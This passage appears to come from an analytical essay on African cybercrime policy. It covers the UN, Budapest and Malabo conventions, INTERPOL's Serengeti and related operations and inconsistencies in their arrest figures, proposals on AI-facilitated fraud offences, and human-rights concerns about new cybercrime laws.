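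The newest treaty is the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It sets standards for collecting and sharing electronic evidence and creates another round-the-clock contact network, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. As its full title indicates, countries can also use it to share electronic evidence of other serious crimes.

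| Convention | In force | African members | African countries that have only signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest | yes | 13 (June 2026) | 1, South Africa |
| Malabo | since June 2023 | 16 to 20, depending on the source | several |
| United Nations | no | 0 | 25 (September 2026) |

The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, from July 2026, lists 22 of the 25 signatories. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the other three, Madagascar, Botswana and Gabon, which signed in September. Only six of the 25 belong to the Budapest Convention. The UN treaty could therefore help Africa mainly by connecting the other 19, including South Africa, Uganda and Tanzania, with countries they now have to approach through separate agreements.

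That benefit may be years away. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the treaty by early December 2026, but only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified it. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. At that pace the fortieth would come around 2040, although it could come sooner because parliaments often need a year or two before the first large group ratifies. The United States, where many of the companies that hold the evidence are based, has not signed.

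A country may also ratify a treaty without applying all of it. Qatar declared that it would not be bound by the three articles that matter most for sextortion, which cover child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

Skweyiya-Gushu argues that Africa has enough legal frameworks and mainly needs institutions that can work together under pressure. He recommends regular exercises modelled on Locked Shields, in which about 4,000 people from 41 countries defended simulated networks in 2026. INTERPOL and the UN's telecommunications agency held a smaller drill in Brazzaville in July 2025. He is right that countries with a treaty still have to staff their contact points, but they also need a legal basis, however much they practise. Zambia, for example, where police broke up the costliest fraud in INTERPOL's 2025 operations, is outside the Budapest Convention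 and had not signed the UN treaty by late September 2026.

### Five operations and 4,156 arrests

African police can plan and carry out joint operations with INTERPOL. Before an operation, INTERPOL and security companies give investigators lists of suspicious internet addresses and servers, and often train them. Police then make arrests over several weeks or months.

| Operation | Period | Countries | Arrests | Money recovered |
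|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serengeti 2.0 | June to August 2025 | 19 | 1,209 | $97.4 million |
| Contender 3.0 | July to August 2025 | 14 | 260 | unclear |
| Sentinel | October to November 2025 | 19 | 574 | about $3 million |
| Red Card 2.0 | December 2025 to January 2026 | 16 | 651 | over $4.3 million |
| Serengeti III | June to August 2026 | 21 | 1,462 | over $105 million |

The first four operations led to 2,694 arrests in total, yet INTERPOL announced "more than 1,500" in August 2026. The likely reason is an error in its report, which gives 120 arrests for Serengeti 2.0 and so brings the total to 1,605. The footnote cites INTERPOL's announcement of August 2025, which gives 1,209, and INTERPOL repeated "over 1,200" in a later article. Somebody may have dropped the last digit. INTERPOL therefore seems to have understated the total by almost 1,100.

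The same paragraph of the report has other mistakes. It dates Serengeti 2.0 to early 2025 instead of the summer, and places it in Angola, South Africa and Uganda, although the original announcement does not list Uganda as a participant. It also leaves out Zambia, yet gives losses of 300 million dollars, which was the estimate for the Zambian fraud alone. For Contender 3.0, the report describes 2.8 million dollars as money recovered, but INTERPOL's *260 suspected scammers arrested in pan-African cybercrime operation* gives that figure as the amount 1,463 victims had lost.

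Serengeti III, the largest operation so far, came after the report. INTERPOL's *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026) announced the results on 22 October and linked the cases to losses of more than 385 million dollars. The method behind the 484 million figure would therefore imply that Africa's losses fell by about a fifth in 2026.

Police in Uganda made a quarter of the arrests, detaining 365 foreign nationals from two fraud rings (Pogorelec, 2026, *Africa cybercrime crackdown nets 1,462 arrests and over $105 million*). The rings used call centres, scripts and fake trading platforms to sell nonexistent investments to pensioners in Asia. In Nigeria, police arrested a man suspected of phishing and business e-mail fraud who had collected about 2.1 million e-mail addresses. Other cases involved a malicious loan app in Tanzania and fraudulent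 car imports in Gabon. Pogorelec does not mention AI in any of these cases, although the rings in Uganda could have used it to write or translate their scripts.

### What arrests reveal about deterrence

Franck Kié, a cybersecurity consultant who founded the Cyber Africa Forum, sees the operations as a sign that cooperation works. He told Radio France Internationale, in an interview republished in allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), that cybercriminals are increasingly tracked down and arrested. The arrest figures support his claim. An operation across 25 African countries in 2023 led to only 14 arrests, according to INTERPOL's *Cybercrime* (2023), while the three Serengeti operations led to 1,006, 1,209 and 1,462 arrests in turn.

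Much of the jump after 2023 came from a change of purpose, as the earlier operation focused on finding compromised computers and networks. The later increase of about 20 per cent a year could mean that police are improving, that there are more offenders to catch, or both.

Deterrence depends on how likely offenders are to be caught and punished, and nobody knows how many offenders there are. The operation's 1,462 arrests would frighten the rest if 5,000 people were committing online fraud in the participating countries. But if 500,000 were, each would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of arrest and might reasonably ignore the operation.

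The effect of arrests also depends on who is arrested. If the organisers of a call centre live in another country, they can replace the arrested staff and reopen elsewhere. Some of the staff may also be trafficking victims, and arresting them deters nobody and punishes the wrong people. INTERPOL is working with the Dutch police on pilot programmes to rehabilitate young offenders, many of whom it believes were recruited and exploited by gangs.

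Police action may have deterred illegal cryptocurrency mining in Angola, though the evidence is limited. In 2025 police closed 25 illegal mining centres, where 60 Chinese nationals were running computers to earn cryptocurrency. In 2026 they closed two and arrested nine suspects. The drop could also mean that operators moved to another country or that police found most of the centres the first time.

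None of INTERPOL's announcements of these five operations gives the number of people later charged or convicted. Courts do sometimes convict. A Zambian court, for example, sentenced 22 Chinese nationals in an earlier fraud case. But INTERPOL writes in its own report that online scam cases "often collapse before trial" and that offenders act with near-total impunity. This is hard to reconcile with its optimistic press releases, unless most arrests do not end in conviction. INTERPOL could check by following the 1,006 people arrested in 2024 and publishing how many were convicted, acquitted or released by a court.

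Recovered money is a better sign of success than arrests, because losing the proceeds hurts even an organiser who was never arrested. Recoveries range from about 10 per cent of the linked losses in Red Card 2.0 to 27 per cent in Serengeti III. These percentages may overstate the police's success. In Serengeti 2.0, the Angolan authorities seized equipment worth more than 37 million dollars and set it aside for the public power supply. If the 97.4 million dollars recovered includes this equipment, more than a third of that sum did not come from fraud victims and will not go back to them. INTERPOL also does not state how much of the rest has gone back to victims.

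### Which recommendations depend on AI

INTERPOL ends its report with 22 strategic recommendations. Seven concern AI or faked media, and perhaps three of those would lose most of their value if criminals stopped using AI. The table compares the main proposals under two assumptions about how much criminals use AI.

| Proposal | If criminals use little AI | If they use a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI training for police, prosecutors and judges | Small benefit | Useful |
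| Public tools for checking videos and recordings | Small benefit | Useful while they are up to date |
| Standard forensic tools and shared regional laboratories | Very useful | Very useful |
| Faster requests for evidence abroad | Very useful | Even more useful, if AI speeds up theft |
| Fraud alerts from mobile money companies to police | Very useful | Very useful |
| Compulsory backups for public institutions | Very useful against ransomware | Very useful against ransomware |

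The recommendations are much sounder than the statistics that introduce them. A government that doubts the 55 per cent figure entirely still has good reason to buy forensic tools and answer requests from other countries faster.

Of the proposals, AI training depends most on the disputed claim. INTERPOL calls the lack of it "the most critical gap", although 94 per cent of countries lack forensic tools. Experiments suggest that short courses do little to help people recognise fakes by eye or ear. A course would be more useful if it taught officers to look for chat histories and saved prompts, ask for the original file and contact AI companies. It should also teach them when to doubt their own suspicions.

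Shared laboratories make sense for small countries. If ten countries each open 50 phones a year, none can easily justify expensive equipment and a full-time specialist, but one laboratory could handle all 500. The phones would have to cross borders, though, and courts would need proof that nobody had tampered with them on the way. Sending staff to the laboratory with the evidence might solve this more simply than a new treaty.

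Police can probably reduce fraud fastest by working with banks and phone companies. A mobile money company can see that dozens of strangers have just paid a newly registered number, and it can hold the payments while someone checks, without knowing whether AI wrote the scam messages. The main drawback is false alarms. If a company processes a million payments a day and wrongly stops one in a thousand, 1,000 customers a day will be unable to pay for things like food or a bus fare. Short holds and a quick way to object would limit the harm.

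Some of INTERPOL's proposals would give police powers that are open to abuse. It recommends that countries buy IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast and reveal which phones are nearby. They can locate a fraudster, but they also register everyone else in range, such as people at a demonstration. The report also recommends that governments require phone companies and financial technology firms to keep data for fraud investigations. It mentions technical safeguards and audits for sharing this data, but does not say who should authorise the use of an IMSI catcher or how long companies should keep the records.

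INTERPOL advises national units to report how many cases they resolve, how much they recover and how often courts accept their evidence. This may be both its most useful recommendation and its least expensive. INTERPOL could use those figures in the next edition of its report to measure police work by results rather than arrests.

### Does AI need its own offences?

Eleven of the 36 countries called for urgent legal reform in areas such as criminalising AI-facilitated fraud. In August 2026 the Ugandan lawmaker Kabasharira also urged African parliaments to update their laws for AI-enabled crime (Parliament of Uganda's *Kabasharira Calls for Unified African Response to Rising Cyber Threats*). But using a deepfake to obtain money is already fraud under almost any criminal code, and the CBEX prosecution in Nigeria does not depend on AI.

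A separate offence of using AI to commit fraud could make convictions harder, because the prosecutor would have to prove both that the defendant deceived someone and that he used AI to do it. Most African forces lack the tools to find evidence of AI use. A separate offence could also slow cooperation between countries. Many countries help with a foreign case only if the act is a crime in both places. Fraud meets that test almost everywhere, but a new AI offence might exist in only one of the two countries.

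The case for new law is stronger where existing offences leave a gap. INTERPOL reports that the laws of some African jurisdictions do not cover the creation of deepfakes. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate but neither publishes it nor demands money may have broken no law, although he has seriously wronged her. Criminal law also usually requires intent, which is hard to assign when an AI agent takes a step that its user did not foresee. A legislature can close the first gap with an offence that covers fabricated intimate images made by any method, including by hand in an editing program.

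Governments are arguing over a possible protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, which they are due to discuss in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. China would also allow advertising, technical and payment firms to be held liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services. Russia proposes a longer list of offences, which includes the criminal use of AI, extremism and offences involving historical content, as well as a general clause for other harmful acts committed through computers.

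Other governments want proof of a need first. Britain would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements leave a real gap. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the act. That test would rule out a new offence for using a chatbot to correct a fraud e-mail, but might allow one for using an AI agent to attack thousands of companies at once. The European Union and New Zealand are also cautious. Anjum and Abdalla agree with them, because the convention uses technology-neutral terms and already covers many crimes committed with AI.

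China's proposal on service providers deserves more attention than its proposed AI offence. Mobile money companies and advertising platforms can often stop a fraud earlier than the police, and liability would give them a reason to try. But the words "should have known" are risky, because a company that fears prosecution may close the account of any customer who looks unusual. Poor people with irregular incomes and weak documents would be among the first to lose access.

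The offence of spreading false information is much harder to defend. Fraud law already punishes lies that cost people money, so the new offence would mainly affect other false statements, including political ones. If a journalist published a recording that appeared to show government corruption, the government could call it a deepfake and prosecute the journalist.

### Objections to the treaties and national laws

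Critics fear that authoritarian governments could abuse the UN convention, as Tennant notes in an account of the signing for the Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime. They are concerned mainly about its rules on evidence, which cover any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A government that punishes insulting the president with five years in prison could therefore ask another country for a critic's messages.

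Supporters reply that the convention cannot be interpreted as permitting the suppression of human rights, and that it lets a country refuse a request made to punish someone for their political opinions. South Africa's justice minister, Mmamoloko Kubayi, presented her country's signature as a commitment to "the rule of law and human rights", according to VOV World's *Hanoi Convention rallies global unity against cyber threats*. Britain, Canada and Australia have also signed.

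The right to refuse protects people only if the country holding the data chooses to use it. If two repressive governments help each other, neither will object. Independent groups could draw attention to such cases, but in January 2026 governments failed to agree on how much those groups may take part in meetings about the convention. Some proposals would restrict them from referring to particular countries, which would make it difficult to report abuse.

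National laws can affect people sooner. INTERPOL presents 17 countries' new or amended cybercrime laws as progress, but does not list them. Its report features eight countries and mentions a law or a bill for only four. For the others, it describes strategies, a new agency, a reporting platform or a budget. It mentions no objections to any of the laws.

It describes Kenya's amendment to its Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act as a measure against SIM swaps and scam calls. The amendment, which President William Ruto signed in October 2025, also lets a government committee order the blocking of websites and widens the offence of online harassment. Rights groups argued that these provisions were vague and that officials could use them against critics. The government answered that the law protects children and victims of fraud and leaves free speech intact. Within days, Kenya's High Court suspended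 the wider harassment provisions until it could hear the case.

Zambia passed two laws in April 2025, one on cybercrime and one on cybersecurity. The American embassy warned its citizens that the cybersecurity law provided for the interception of all electronic communications. Zambia's government denied that the law allowed mass surveillance and said that officials would need a court warrant. Whether the warrant requirement protects people depends on how readily judges grant warrants and whether anyone outside the government can check how officials use them.

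Angola's parliament approved a cybersecurity law in August 2026, with 104 votes in favour from the governing party and 56 against from the main opposition party, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). The law is meant to protect networks and essential services, and companies that commit serious offences can be fined up to 500 times the monthly minimum wage. A law of this kind could prevent more harm than a new AI offence, because many of the attacks in INTERPOL's report exploited weaknesses that the systems' owners could have fixed.

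According to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026), Liberia's president signed a Cybercrime Act together with a Data Protection Act. Passing the two together is sensible, because a government that gives the police more access to personal data should also limit what they may do with it. In allAfrica's *Gambia*, an official of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights similarly argues that the Malabo Convention would help curb unchecked digital surveillance.
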